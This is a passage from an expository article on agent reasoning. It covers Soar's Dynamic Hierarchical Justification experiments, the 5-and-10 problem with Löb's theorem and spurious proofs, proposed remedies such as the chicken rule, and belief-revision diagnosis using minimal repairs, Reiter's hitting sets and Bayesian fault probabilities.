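### Ways to remove an outdated assumption

A designer can try to handle such changes by writing more rules, such as one telling the agent to discard the count and whatever depends on it when an enemy plane leaves. The designer must then foresee every change, at every level, that could make an assumption out of date. Wray and Laird found from TacAir-Soar and other complex agents that this took a great deal of time and still left gaps. Agents built this way failed in ways that were hard to understand and reproduce.

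They therefore looked for a remedy in the architecture itself. One candidate was *Assumption Justification*, which extends truth maintenance to assumptions. When a subtask stores an assumption, the architecture records which higher-level beliefs led to it and withdraws the assumption when they no longer support it. This removes only what the change affects, but it requires a lot of bookkeeping. If one assumption has replaced another, the architecture has to keep the old one in case it must be restored. An assumption may also acquire a second set of reasons before its original ones fail, so the architecture has to check for other reasons before withdrawing it. In a flight simulator, agents with this mechanism took at least twice as long as before and their memory use kept growing, so Wray and Laird abandoned it.

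The method they adopted, *Dynamic Hierarchical Justification*, keeps one set of reasons for a whole subtask. Earlier versions of Soar already had something similar. They recorded the beliefs that caused a subtask to start, called its support set, and deleted the subtask if any of those beliefs failed. That set never changed, though, so it missed any belief the subtask began to use later. The new mechanism updates the set as the agent reasons. In the case of the enemy planes, it works as follows:

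1. The agent starts a subtask to count the planes, and the architecture records the beliefs that caused it to start.
2. The subtask stores a count. The architecture traces which higher-level beliefs the count depends on, including those about each enemy plane, and adds them to the support set.
3. An enemy plane flees, which changes one of those beliefs.
4. The architecture deletes the whole counting subtask, including the count.
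5. The agent counts again, finds the sides equal and can choose the offensive attack.

The mechanism often deletes more than it needs to, because it removes the whole subtask, including beliefs unconnected with the change. Wray and Laird accept this for two reasons. First, the beliefs in a well-designed subtask mostly depend on the same things, so a change that affects one will usually affect the others. Second, the worst-case bookkeeping for a subtask with n beliefs grows in proportion to n, compared with n² for Assumption Justification.

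If an agent stores an aircraft's past altitude inside a subtask, the mechanism deletes that record as soon as the altitude changes. The agent must therefore store anything it has to remember in the top level, where no higher belief can trigger its removal.

Suddenly deleting a subtask can also interrupt an agent at a bad moment. Wray and Laird cite the case of a cook who has to take an injured child to hospital and should turn off the stove before leaving. An agent whose cooking subtask is deleted still needs a rule for turning off the stove and a top-level record that the stove is on.

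### What the experiments measured

Wray and Laird compared the new mechanism with the older fixed support sets in two simulated settings. Other people had built the older agents and already tuned them for performance. The new agents started with the same rules and the same division into subtasks, and the researchers changed rules only where correct behaviour required it.

In the block-stacking test, agents built the three-block tower from each of 981 starting arrangements. Blocks did not move by themselves, so Wray and Laird expected little benefit and used the test mainly to measure the mechanism's overhead. The other test used a scaled-down TacAir-Soar. A lead pilot and a "wing", who follows the lead in formation, flew a ten-minute patrol and intercepted one enemy plane. Each version flew the patrol 99 times. In each run, one randomly chosen pilot kept the logs, and the researchers used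 performance figures only from the other pilot.

| Agent | Mechanism | Rules in the agent | Rule firings (mean) | Computing time (mean, ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block stacking | old | 188 | 720 | 413 |
| Block stacking | new | 175 | 856 | 392 |
| Lead pilot | old | 591 | 2,438 | 1,683 |
| Lead pilot | new | 539 | 2,064 | 1,030 |
| Wing pilot | old | 591 | 16,540 | 12,576 |
| Wing pilot | new | 539 | 6,321 | 2,175 |

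The new agents needed 7 to 9 per cent fewer rules, which Wray and Laird use as a rough measure of design effort. In the pilots, they could delete 44 rules that only kept subtasks consistent with the levels above. In the block-stacking agent, they removed 29 rules but had to add 16, mostly to decide what to do next if the agent lost a subtask while holding a block. The older agent could not solve any problem that began with a block in the gripper, so the new mechanism had exposed a gap in that agent's knowledge.

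The savings in computing time are harder to interpret. The block-stacking agent repeated a lot of work, making 62 per cent more decisions about subtasks. It still finished slightly sooner because Soar could match its rules against memory faster. Wray and Laird do not expect that advantage to hold in general. The wing pilot's large saving came mainly from a side effect: its steering commands were now stored at the top level, where every subtask could read them, so it stopped issuing the same command twice.

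Converting the pilots took 235 changes to their rules. Some of the old rules had relied on contradictions. For example, some cleared temporary data when a subtask was still running after the conditions for starting it had ceased to hold. The new mechanism deleted such subtasks at once, so these cleanup rules never ran.

The rules for firing a missile caused a more serious problem. One subtask covered both pressing the button and waiting for the missile to clear the aircraft, and it could start only if no missile was in the air. With the old rules, the new mechanism deleted this subtask as soon as it detected the missile. The agent then started again, and ended up firing all its missiles without success. Wray and Laird solved this by making the wait a separate subtask. The average time between an enemy coming into range and the agent firing still rose from 0.27 to 0.95 seconds, but no enemy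 escaped as a result.

The two tests measured the mechanism's overhead, but not how often outdated assumptions cause agents to make errors. The only evidence on such errors is one small demonstration, in which Wray and Laird tested both block-stacking agents by making block 3 suddenly appear under block 2. The older agent failed because its designer had assumed that blocks stay where they are. The new agent had no special rule for blocks that move either, but it dropped the outdated subtask and put block 2 on top of block 3, as the tower required.

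### What other architectures did

Soar's developers built Dynamic Hierarchical Justification into Soar 8, and Wray and Laird report that more than three years of use confirmed the drop in development costs. Theo, an architecture from around 1990, instead allowed no assumptions apart from sensor readings. This removed the problem, but Theo generally could not remember what it had sensed earlier as a result.

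RETSINA, a planning system from the 1990s, kept all its beliefs in one store and later gained monitors. As it built a plan, it set up a monitor for each condition the plan relied on. When one of those conditions changed, the monitor alerted the planner, which checked whether the plan needed repair. This was slower than automatic deletion, but the planner could keep the parts of a plan that still worked.

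How much checking is worthwhile depends on how fast the world changes. Wray and Laird cite 1991 experiments by Kinny and Georgeff that compared "bold" agents, which never reconsidered their plans, with "cautious" agents, which reconsidered before every step. Bold agents did better when the surroundings changed slowly, and cautious agents did better when the surroundings changed fast.

Dynamic Hierarchical Justification still leaves some contradictions for the designer to handle. It compares a subtask's assumptions with the levels above, not with one another, and it never deletes an agent's top-level memories. The delivery robot keeps all eight beliefs in a single list, so the mechanism would have no subtask to delete. The belief "the reader is green" would stay until the robot checked the reader again or a rule removed the belief.

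## When a planner that reasons about itself goes wrong without contradicting itself

None of the delivery robot's eight beliefs is about the robot's own program. A planner that also has a description of its own program can choose badly even when all its beliefs are true and every step of its reasoning is valid.

The usual example is the *5-and-10 problem*. An agent whose only goal is to get as much money as possible can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and some sensible-looking programs take the five. Alex Flint, an independent researcher, retold the problem as a parable about an autonomous car.

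### The car's algorithm

A passenger gets into the car and names a destination. The fast route arrives at 1pm and the slow one at 2pm. The car has an accurate road map and an accurate description of its own decision program, and its goal is to arrive as early as possible. It chooses a route like this:

1. List the routes, FAST and SLOW.
2. List the possible arrival times: 1pm, 2pm and 3pm.
3. Write out every sentence of the form "if the car takes FAST, it arrives at x, and if it takes SLOW, it arrives at y". There are nine.
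4. Shuffle the nine sentences.
5. Go through them in order. For each one, search for a proof of up to a million characters, using what the car knows about the roads and its own program. As soon as a proof turns up, stop and take the route with the earlier time in that sentence.

The map alone implies "if FAST then 1pm, and if SLOW then 2pm", and a car that proves this sentence first will take the fast route. But in the parable, the shuffle puts a different sentence, P, at the top of the list: "if FAST then 3pm, and if SLOW then 2pm". P gives the wrong time for FAST, so you would expect the car to find no proof of it and move on.

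In Flint's original version of step 5, the car looked for a proof that each sentence was *consistent* with what it knew. A commenter called JBlack found two faults in this. A sentence and its denial can each be consistent with the same knowledge, so a car that accepted whatever was consistent could accept both. The search would also never succeed, because proving that a sentence is consistent with the car's knowledge would prove that the knowledge itself is consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof for a consistent system of this kind. Flint then changed the step so that the car looks for a proof of the sentence itself, and the rest of the parable still works.

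### Löb's theorem

To reason about its own program, the car has to reason about what it can prove. It can do this if its knowledge includes Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI safety* that a number can encode a proof, so a sentence of arithmetic can state that some sentence φ has a proof. Logicians write this sentence as □φ.

Löb's theorem, from 1955, applies to any system of this kind:

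if the system proves □φ → φ, then it proves φ.

The condition □φ → φ means "if φ is provable, then φ is true". By Löb's theorem, even a trustworthy system can prove this condition only for sentences that it can prove anyway. A system that took it as an axiom for every φ would therefore prove everything, including contradictions. The standard logic of provability avoids this by leaving the axiom out, as *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out.

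The proof needs three facts about provability. If the system proves a sentence, it can also prove that the sentence is provable. If a conditional and its first part are both provable, so is its second part. The system can itself prove both of these facts. The proof also needs a self-referring sentence ψ, which can be constructed with Gödel's methods and is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ".

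*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives a proof with limits on the length of every step. Without the limits, the proof starts by assuming that the system proves □φ → φ.

1. Suppose ψ is provable. Then "if ψ is provable, then φ" is provable too, because the two are equivalent.
2. "ψ is provable" is then also provable.
3. From steps 1 and 2, φ is provable.
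4. By the assumption, if φ is provable, then φ is true. So the system has shown that if ψ is provable, then φ.
5. That conditional is equivalent to ψ, so the system has proved ψ.
6. The system can therefore prove that ψ is provable.
7. From steps 4 and 6, it proves φ.

### How the car proves the sentence

To prove P, the car only needs to prove "if P is provable, then P". Its knowledge of its own program makes this easy:

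1. Suppose P is provable.
2. P is first on the list, so the car finds the proof and takes the route with the earlier time in P, which is SLOW.
3. According to the map, SLOW arrives at 2pm. So "if SLOW then 2pm" is true.
4. A car that takes SLOW does not take FAST. So "if FAST then 3pm" is true, because its first part is false.
5. Both halves of P are true, so P is true.

By Löb's theorem, P is then provable outright. The car finds the proof, takes the slow route and arrives at 2pm.

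Step 2 requires the car to know the order of its own search. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) identifies this kind of self-knowledge as the dangerous part. An agent can infer "I will find that proof and act on it" from "a proof exists" only if it knows that it won't find another proof first.

The shuffle does not always lead to a bad result. The table shows what happens when each of six sentences comes first. It leaves out the three that give both routes the same time, because the parable doesn't explain how the car breaks ties.

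| Time given for FAST | Time given for SLOW | Route the car takes if it proves the sentence | Is the sentence then true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1pm | 2pm | FAST | yes |
| 1pm | 3pm | FAST | yes |
| 3pm | 2pm | SLOW | yes |
| 2pm | 1pm | SLOW | no, SLOW arrives at 2pm |
| 2pm | 3pm | FAST | no, FAST arrives at 1pm |
| 3pm | 1pm | SLOW | no, SLOW arrives at 2pm |

The first three sentences are provable. A proof of any of the last three would make that sentence false, so a sound system cannot prove any of them. The sentence in the second row gives the wrong time for SLOW, but the car still takes the right route. A self-fulfilling proof must give the correct time for the route the car takes, but it can give any time for the other route.

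The proof can also come from outside the agent. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (cousin_it, 2012) describes an agent that receives proofs from a separate program, checks them, and acts on those that are valid. (cousin_it is Vladimir Slepnev, and UDT is updateless decision theory, which deals with choices that other programs may be able to predict.) Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. The separate program looks only for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and that, if the agent does anything else, it gets at most 5. By Löb's theorem, the program finds such a proof. The proof is valid, so the agent's check does not prevent it from taking action 1. Vladimir Nesov, who worked with Slepnev on these problems, commented that the separate program differs from an ordinary proof search only in ignoring the natural proofs.

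### Proofs of limited length

JBlack raised another objection, which the correction to step 5 does not answer. Löb's theorem is about proofs of any length, but the car stops looking for a proof after a million characters.

Critch's version of the theorem covers this case. Write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of at most k characters", and let p(k) be a sentence about the number k. Suppose the system proves that, for every k,

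□ₖp(k) → p(k).

Then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. Critch's full statement allows length limits other than k, provided they grow fast enough. For systems whose proofs can be checked efficiently, a limit that grows faster than the logarithm of k should be enough.

For the car, p(k) is the sentence P when the search stops at k characters. The five-step argument works for every k, so P is provable once the limit is large enough. The car can also find the proof within its limit, because one general proof covers every large k, and applying it to a particular limit adds little more than the limit's digits.

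Nobody knows whether a million characters is enough, and Levine lists the size of the threshold as an open problem. Flint's conclusion that the car *must* take the slow route holds for some larger limit, but it hasn't been proved for the limit in the parable. A car that stopped too early to prove P could still prove the sentence it can read off the map, and would take the fast route. More computing time can therefore make the answer worse, as it can with the robot's contradictory beliefs, even though the car's beliefs are consistent.

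Critch developed the theorem for a setting in which self-fulfilling proofs help. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A program called FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it finds a proof, within k characters, that the opponent will cooperate with it. For large k, two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each seems to be waiting for the other, by the same kind of reasoning that sends the car along the slow route. Critch put the case to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them got it wrong at first, most by predicting defection or by giving an invalid argument for cooperation. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*,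 have since formalized games between programs with such limits on proof length in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every proof.

### Where the car's reasoning fails

The car reaches no false conclusions, unlike the planners in earlier sections, which reached them through false beliefs, faulty rules or a contradiction. The car takes SLOW and arrives at 2pm, and "if FAST then 3pm" is true because the car never takes FAST.

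The map also implies "if FAST then 1pm". Both conditionals are true in any world where the car takes SLOW, although they look contradictory. Together they entail only that the car does not take FAST, which is true. The actual world is a model of everything the car believes and proves, so the car's beliefs are consistent and correct.

To compare the routes, the car needs to know when it *would* arrive if it took FAST. Philosophers call a statement of this kind a counterfactual. The car's program mistakenly uses "if FAST then 3pm" as a counterfactual, although the sentence is true only because the car doesn't take FAST. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call the proof of such a sentence a *spurious proof*. Its premises are consistent and it would not work for every conclusion, so it is not a vacuous proof.

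Once P is provable, the car can also derive from its own program that it takes SLOW. If it then supposes that it takes FAST, the two contradict each other, and by explosion the car can derive any arrival time. When the car drops the supposition, each result becomes a true conditional beginning "if FAST". No contradiction remains, so a consistency check on the car's beliefs would find nothing wrong.

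The same thing can happen when a program evaluates somebody else's choice. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a procedure that has to identify the best action available to an agent that always chooses Low. The three actions, High, Med and Low, yield 3, 2 and 1. The procedure starts with the highest payoff and looks for an action that provably leads to it. If it tries Med before High, it can prove that if the agent takes Med, the payoff is 3, because the agent provably never takes Med. It then reports Med as the best action.

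Experience won't correct the car's error either, because the car never drives the fast route and so never observes itself arriving at 1pm. Demski and Garrabrant therefore describe the error as stable, meaning that more learning or more thinking does not remove it.

### Keeping the car's own program out of the estimate

The obvious remedy, which Flint also suggests, is to work out each route's arrival time from the map and compare the results. The delivery robot's belief 7 similarly states what happens when the robot drives through an open door, regardless of why it decided to.

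The drawback is that the car ignores facts about itself that might matter. Flint imagines a car whose program takes left turns quickly and right turns slowly. Such a car should avoid routes with many right turns, but it can't work that out from the map. A designer could add turning speeds to the estimate by hand. Designers who want a car to discover such facts for itself have to let it examine its own program and find a way to keep its choice of route out of the estimate.

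Benson-Tilsen considers a similar remedy, in which the agent asks what would happen to any program that chose a given action. This gives the right answers in simple cases, but Benson-Tilsen sets it aside because the aim is to understand agents that use logic to recognise copies of themselves in the world, as they would need to when another program is running the same code.

Another option is to avoid comparing actions. Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, points out that the problem arises because the agent needs to know what would have happened under the action it rejects. An agent that only has to prove its chosen action good enough doesn't need this. If the passenger has to arrive by 1:30pm, the car can look for a route that provably gets there by then. The car then takes the route the proof is about, so the conclusion is true of the actual journey.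 Planners like Green's work this way.

This protection disappears when the agent has a fallback option. Suppose the car takes FAST by default and switches only if it can prove that SLOW is better. The car has to compare the routes again, and it switches if it proves "if FAST then 3pm, and if SLOW then 2pm".

### The chicken rule

Nesov proposed a remedy that uses the car's own behaviour to block the spurious proof. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, a 2011 post by Slepnev, sets it out in three steps. For the car, they would be:

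1. If the car can prove that it does not take some route, take that route at once.
2. Otherwise, for each route, find an arrival time such that "if the car takes this route, it arrives at this time" is provable.
3. Take the route with the earliest time.

People call step 1 the *chicken rule*, or "playing chicken with the universe". Suppose the car could prove "if FAST then 3pm". It can also prove "if FAST then 1pm" from the map, and it can't arrive at both times, so it could prove that it does not take FAST. Step 1 would then make it take FAST, and the car would have proved something false. A sound system never proves anything false, so it contains no proof of "if FAST then 3pm". In step 2, the car can find only the times from the map, so it takes the fast route.

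Slepnev's version needs a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that can tell in one step whether a sentence is provable. A real car would have to limit its search in step 1. That limit would have to be somewhat longer than the one in step 2, because a proof of "the car does not take FAST" has to contain both conditionals and the step that combines them.

The rule works because an absurd conditional that makes an action look good turns out false when the agent acts on it, while one that makes an action look bad, such as "if FAST then 3pm", is true because the agent avoids the action. The wiki page *5-and-10* describes a version of the problem in which an agent reasons that it will never take the $5. Since a false statement implies anything, the agent concludes that taking the $5 implies an enormous payoff, so it takes the $5. A sound agent can't do this, because it would be taking the $5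 after proving that it never does.

Benson-Tilsen uses this difference to get the effect of the chicken rule without a separate first step. For each action, the agent tests the best possible outcome first. If it could prove that it doesn't take some action, the first conditional it found would make that action look as good as possible. For the simple agents in the paper, which know their search order and can tell whether any given sentence is provable, Benson-Tilsen proves that this is the only search strategy guaranteed to find the best action.

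Benson-Tilsen still calls the rule not fully satisfactory, because it makes the agent sabotage its own self-knowledge, and an agent that could edit its own code might delete the rule. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities. The closest equivalent would be to take any action that has probability zero, but in one framework this may only raise the probability from zero to an infinitesimal.

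The rule does not help an agent whose beliefs contradict one another. If the car's knowledge also contained the delivery robot's eight beliefs, the car could prove both that it does not take FAST and that it does not take SLOW. Under Step 1, it would then take whichever route it checked first.

### Keeping the choice uncertain

An agent that reasons with probabilities faces another form of this problem. The probability of arriving at 3pm given that the car takes FAST is the probability that both happen, divided by the probability that the car takes FAST. If the car is certain that it will take SLOW, both of those probabilities are 0, and 0/0 is undefined.

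Leaving the car slightly unsure of its choice seems a natural way to let it consider the other route without a contradiction from which it could prove anything. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure that its program picks the quicker route and, independently, 99.9 per cent sure that FAST is quicker. If it considers taking SLOW, either the program has failed and FAST is quicker (0.01 × 0.999 = 0.00999), or the program has worked and SLOW is quicker (0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099). The first explanation is about ten times as likely, so the car keeps roughly its old estimate of how long SLOW takes.

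Demski and Garrabrant argue that this is often not enough. A spurious proof can still work in the scenarios where the agent is sure of its situation. The agent's estimates can also be well defined but unreasonable. In their example, an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly, because a damaged agent would do many other harmful things. If it goes left for that reason, it does so without learning anything about the right path.

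They also discuss having the agent actually take each action occasionally, which researchers call *epsilon-exploration*. A car that took a random route one day in a hundred would soon observe that FAST arrives at 1pm. The car must not be able to predict which days will be random, or it could treat them as a special case and learn nothing about ordinary days. One way to ensure this is to have the agent switch actions whenever it is too sure what it will do, a method similar to the chicken rule.

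For a car that makes the same trip every day, this is probably the most practical of these remedies if the designers insist on letting it reason about itself. It is less useful for a choice the agent makes only once. It can also mislead the agent, since doing something once unexpectedly may have different results from doing it habitually. Demski and Garrabrant's example is an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A rare, random theft might go unpunished, but nobody would hire an applicant whose code made it steal regularly. Similarly, if thousands of cars ran the same program, a single car that took FAST at random would arrive at 1pm, but if they all switched to FAST, there might be a traffic jam.

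### Preferring shorter proofs

The proof that FAST arrives at 1pm follows directly from the map, while the proof that it arrives at 3pm uses Löb's theorem. So perhaps the car should trust whichever conditional has the shorter proof. This works in the plain 5-and-10 problem, where, as Demski and Garrabrant note, an agent that tries short proofs first takes the $10.

The advantage is easy to lose. Suppose the fast route runs through a city, and its arrival time takes a long traffic calculation. Any natural proof of "if FAST then 1pm" has to include that calculation. The spurious proof of "if FAST then 3pm" can leave it out, because that proof doesn't depend on how long FAST takes. cousin_it pointed out that a designer could cause this by accident, for instance by having the program look first at the actions likely to have short proofs.

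Scott Garrabrant nevertheless put forward an informal conjecture along these lines at a 2015 workshop. If "if A then B" has a much shorter proof than "if A then not B", the conjecture went, then B really is what would have happened had A been true. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* refutes it with a very small program. An agent chooses between two actions:

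- Action 1 pays $10 if Peano Arithmetic is consistent, and nothing if it is not.
- Action 2 pays $5.

The agent takes action 1 if Peano Arithmetic proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets $10". Otherwise it takes action 2.

Peano Arithmetic is consistent, so action 1 would have paid $10. The agent takes action 2, however, because Peano Arithmetic does not prove the sentence it is looking for. What Peano Arithmetic does prove is that if the agent takes action 1, it gets nothing:

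1. Suppose the agent takes action 1 and gets some money. Then Peano Arithmetic is consistent, because otherwise action 1 would pay nothing.
2. The agent takes action 1 only if its search succeeds. So Peano Arithmetic proves that action 1 pays $10. It can also check that the search succeeds, so it proves that the agent takes action 1 and gets the $10.
3. Peano Arithmetic therefore proves the supposition in step 1. Since it is consistent, it stays consistent when the supposition is added to it.
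4. So Peano Arithmetic with the supposition added proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only a contradictory system can do this, so Peano Arithmetic can prove the supposition false.

Only the wrong conditional has a proof, so the conjecture selects it. The result is similar if the agent searches only proofs of up to n characters. The proof that action 1 pays nothing is then short, and its length grows only with the logarithm of n. Peano Arithmetic now also contains a proof that action 1 pays $10, which simulates the agent and shows that it doesn't take action 1. But that proof must be longer than n characters, because otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1.

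The post traces the fault to step 2, where the reasoning runs backwards from the agent's action to its cause, the successful search. This is valid logic but a poor way to work out what an action would bring about. To find an action's effect in a causal diagram, a statistician first cuts the links between the action and its causes, then follows only the links that lead forward. The post concludes that logic does not yet have a good equivalent of this cut.

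*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to fix the example by revising the conjecture. The new version takes "Peano Arithmetic is consistent" and "the agent takes action 1" as premises, though they openly contradict each other, and compares the lengths of the proofs of each payoff. The proof that the agent gets $10 takes only a few lines from the rules of the game, while the proof that it gets nothing has to go through Gödel's theorem, so the comparison favours $10, the right answer. The post now opens with a note that this version also has a counterexample. *Counterfactual Induction* later built the idea into a variant of logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved or refuted.

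## Why the faulty belief is hard to identify

Unlike the car's beliefs, the delivery robot's eight beliefs contradict one another, so at least one must be false, but the contradiction doesn't show which.

### What a failed prediction refutes

Physicists meet the same difficulty when an experiment goes against them. The French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, argued that an experiment can refute a group of hypotheses but never a single hypothesis in isolation. Suppose premises P₁, …, Pₙ together entail a prediction, and the prediction turns out false. All that follows is

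not P₁, or not P₂, or … or not Pₙ.

In one of Duhem's examples, Franz Neumann held that polarised light vibrates parallel to what physicists call the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener worked out that, if so, two overlapping beams should produce a certain pattern of light and dark bands. He ran the experiment, found no such bands and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener's prediction also assumed, among other things, that the brightness of the light depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's claim is consistent with Wiener's result if brightness depends on average potential energy instead.

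Duhem compared physicists to doctors, who must work out an illness from its effects on the whole body, whereas a watchmaker can examine each wheel of a stopped watch until he finds the broken one. A program can likewise examine its beliefs one at a time, but this helps less than one might hope, because examining a false belief alone doesn't show that it is false. For example, "The night lock is on" is consistent by itself whether or not the lock is on.

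### Minimal inconsistent subsets and minimal repairs

A program can at least narrow down where the conflict lies. A *minimal inconsistent subset* is a contradictory set of sentences that becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. The robot's list has two:

- {1, 2, 3, 4}: the green reader implies an open door, and the night lock implies a shut one.
- {3, 4, 5, 6}: the camera report implies an open door, and the night lock implies a shut one.

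Beliefs 7 and 8 are in neither set. They may be false, but they play no part in the contradiction.

A set of sentences is a *minimal repair* if removing all of them makes the rest consistent but removing only some of them does not. The robot has six minimal repairs: {3}, {4}, {1, 5}, {1, 6}, {2, 5} and {2, 6}. A minimal repair doesn't have to contain the fewest sentences possible. The repair {1, 5} is minimal because restoring belief 1 brings back the first conflict and restoring belief 5 brings back the second. Removing beliefs 1 and 3 also works, but {1, 3} isn't minimal because removing belief 3 is enough.

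Logic alone gives no reason to prefer any of the six repairs. Each leaves a consistent list of beliefs, but the lists lead to different conclusions. Without belief 3 the robot concludes that the door is open, and without beliefs 2 and 6 it concludes that the door is shut. Removing one sentence isn't necessarily safer than removing two, because the count depends on how the designer wrote the rules. If beliefs 1 and 5 were a single sentence, "a green reader means an open door, and so does a camera report of one", then removing that one sentence would also be a repair.

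The number of repairs can also grow exponentially with the number of contradictions. If a warehouse robot's list describes each of n shelves as both full and empty, it contains n separate contradictions. A minimal repair removes one sentence from each pair, so there are 2ⁿ minimal repairs. Ten shelves give 1,024 repairs, and twenty give 1,048,576. Diagnosing faults in electronic devices presents the same problem. Siddiqi and Huang note that the number of possible diagnoses can grow exponentially with the number of components, while only one diagnosis matches the actual faults.

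### Reiter's hitting sets

In *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, Reiter (1987) gave a general method for finding every minimal repair, though he was writing about faulty devices. The method starts from a description of how a device behaves when all its components work and an observation that contradicts this description. A *conflict set* is a set of components that cannot all be working, given the observation. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components whose failure would remove the contradiction. If each of the robot's beliefs counts as a component, conflict sets are inconsistent subsets of its beliefs and diagnoses are minimal repairs.

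A *hitting set* for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets. A removal eliminates every contradiction if and only if it takes at least one member from each conflict set. *How should I compute my candidates?* (2022) still defines the link between conflicts and diagnoses this way.

The program doesn't need a list of all the conflicts in advance. It builds a tree, calling a theorem prover whenever it needs another conflict. For the robot, the search could run like this:

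1. The prover finds the conflict {1, 2, 3, 4}. The program starts four branches, each removing one of these beliefs.
2. Without belief 3 the rest are consistent, so {3} is a repair. The same goes for {4}.
3. Without belief 1 the prover finds the conflict {3, 4, 5, 6}. This conflict doesn't contain belief 2 either, so the program reuses it on that branch without calling the prover.
4. The program extends the branches for beliefs 1 and 2 by removing one more belief from {3, 4, 5, 6}. It drops any branch that now includes belief 3 or 4, because it already has a smaller repair.
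5. The four remaining branches give {1, 5}, {1, 6}, {2, 5} and {2, 6}, and the prover confirms that each leaves a consistent list.

This takes eight calls to the prover, while testing every possible set of removals could take up to 256. The search also starts with the repairs that remove the fewest sentences, so a program can stop early if larger repairs are too unlikely. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson later found that Reiter's published algorithm could miss some diagnoses, and supplied a corrected version.

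### Ranking the suspects

Duhem's argument shows that logic cannot single out the false premise, but other kinds of reasoning might. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes the philosopher Larry Laudan's reply that a response to the evidence can be logically possible without being reasonable. For example, someone who knows that a badge reader often sticks on green has good reason to suspect the reader first.

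de Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, turned such knowledge into numbers. Their program, the General Diagnostic Engine, starts with the probability that each component fails, taken from the manufacturer or from experience. It assumes that components fail independently. The probability that one particular set of components has failed, and no others, is then

(the failure probabilities of those in the set, multiplied together) × (the probabilities that each of the others works, multiplied together).

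In the robot example, a reading fails if it is false, and a rule fails if the link it describes has broken, as when the door's motor dies. The example uses invented failure probabilities: 0.01 for each rule (beliefs 1, 3 and 5), 0.02 for the night lock reading (belief 4), and 0.10 each for the reader and camera readings (beliefs 2 and 6).

The contradiction rules out some combinations of failures, because at least one belief in each conflict must have failed. Of the 64 combinations involving beliefs 1 to 6, 57 meet this condition. Their probabilities add up to about 0.0413, and dividing by that total gives the following:

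| Beliefs that failed | Probability, given the contradiction |
|---|---|
| 4 only | 0.38 |
| 2 and 6 | 0.23 |
| 3 only | 0.19 |
| 1 and 6 | 0.02 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.02 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.002 |
| any larger combination | 0.16 |

Removing the fewest beliefs is therefore not always the best guess. It is more likely that beliefs 2 and 6 are both false than that belief 3 alone is false, because those two readings are much less reliable than the rule.

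The robot can also ask how likely it is that the fault includes belief 3 or belief 4:

1. At least one of them fails with probability 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.0298. Either failure explains both conflicts.
2. At least one of beliefs 1 and 2 fails with probability 1 − 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.109, and the same holds for beliefs 5 and 6. Both pairs contain a failure with probability 0.109² ≈ 0.0119.
3. The conflicts are explained without beliefs 3 and 4 with probability 0.9702 × 0.0119 ≈ 0.0115.
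4. The total is 0.0298 + 0.0115 = 0.0413, and 0.0298 / 0.0413 ≈ 0.72.

Before the contradiction, belief 4 was more trustworthy than beliefs 2 and 6. Afterwards, the probability that it is faulty is 0.48, compared with 0.33 for each of the other two. Belief 4 is in both conflicts, so if it is correct, explaining them usually requires two other faulty beliefs.

Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, found similar reversals in the history of science. Nineteenth-century astronomers discovered that Newton's theory did not account for a gradual speeding-up of the moon's apparent motion. The prediction from the theory also assumed that effects such as tidal friction were too small to matter. If a scientist gave Newton's theory a probability of 0.60 and this extra assumption 0.90, then on Dorling's figures the failed prediction should lower the theory's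 probability only to 0.56 but the assumption's to 0.07. This is because very few rival theories could explain the moon's motion, so replacing Newton's theory would hardly have helped.

Such calculations are only as good as the probabilities that go into them. Strevens argues in *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001) that the standard solution begs the question against people who think Duhem's problem has no solution, and proposes a different one. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine's view of knowledge raises a related difficulty for Laudan, since on that view the principles for choosing between revisions can themselves be revised. A robot's designer has one advantage over a physicist, because maintenance records can show how often badge readers stick, while nobody has a record of how often theories of gravity fail. The probabilities for the rules are harder to justify, because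 a new rule has little history.

### Choosing what to check next

More evidence can reveal which belief is faulty, even though better arithmetic can't. The robot can't check the door itself, so suppose a caretaker looks at it and reports correctly whether it is open.

If the door is open, beliefs 3 and 4 cannot both be right, and only the repairs {3} and {4} remain. If it is shut, those two are ruled out and the other four remain. The table shows how each belief's probability of failure changes. In the rare combinations that leave the door's state undetermined, the calculation gives open and shut equal probability.

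| Belief | At first | After the contradiction | Door seen open | Door seen shut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 5 (each) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 2 or 6 (each) | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.01 |

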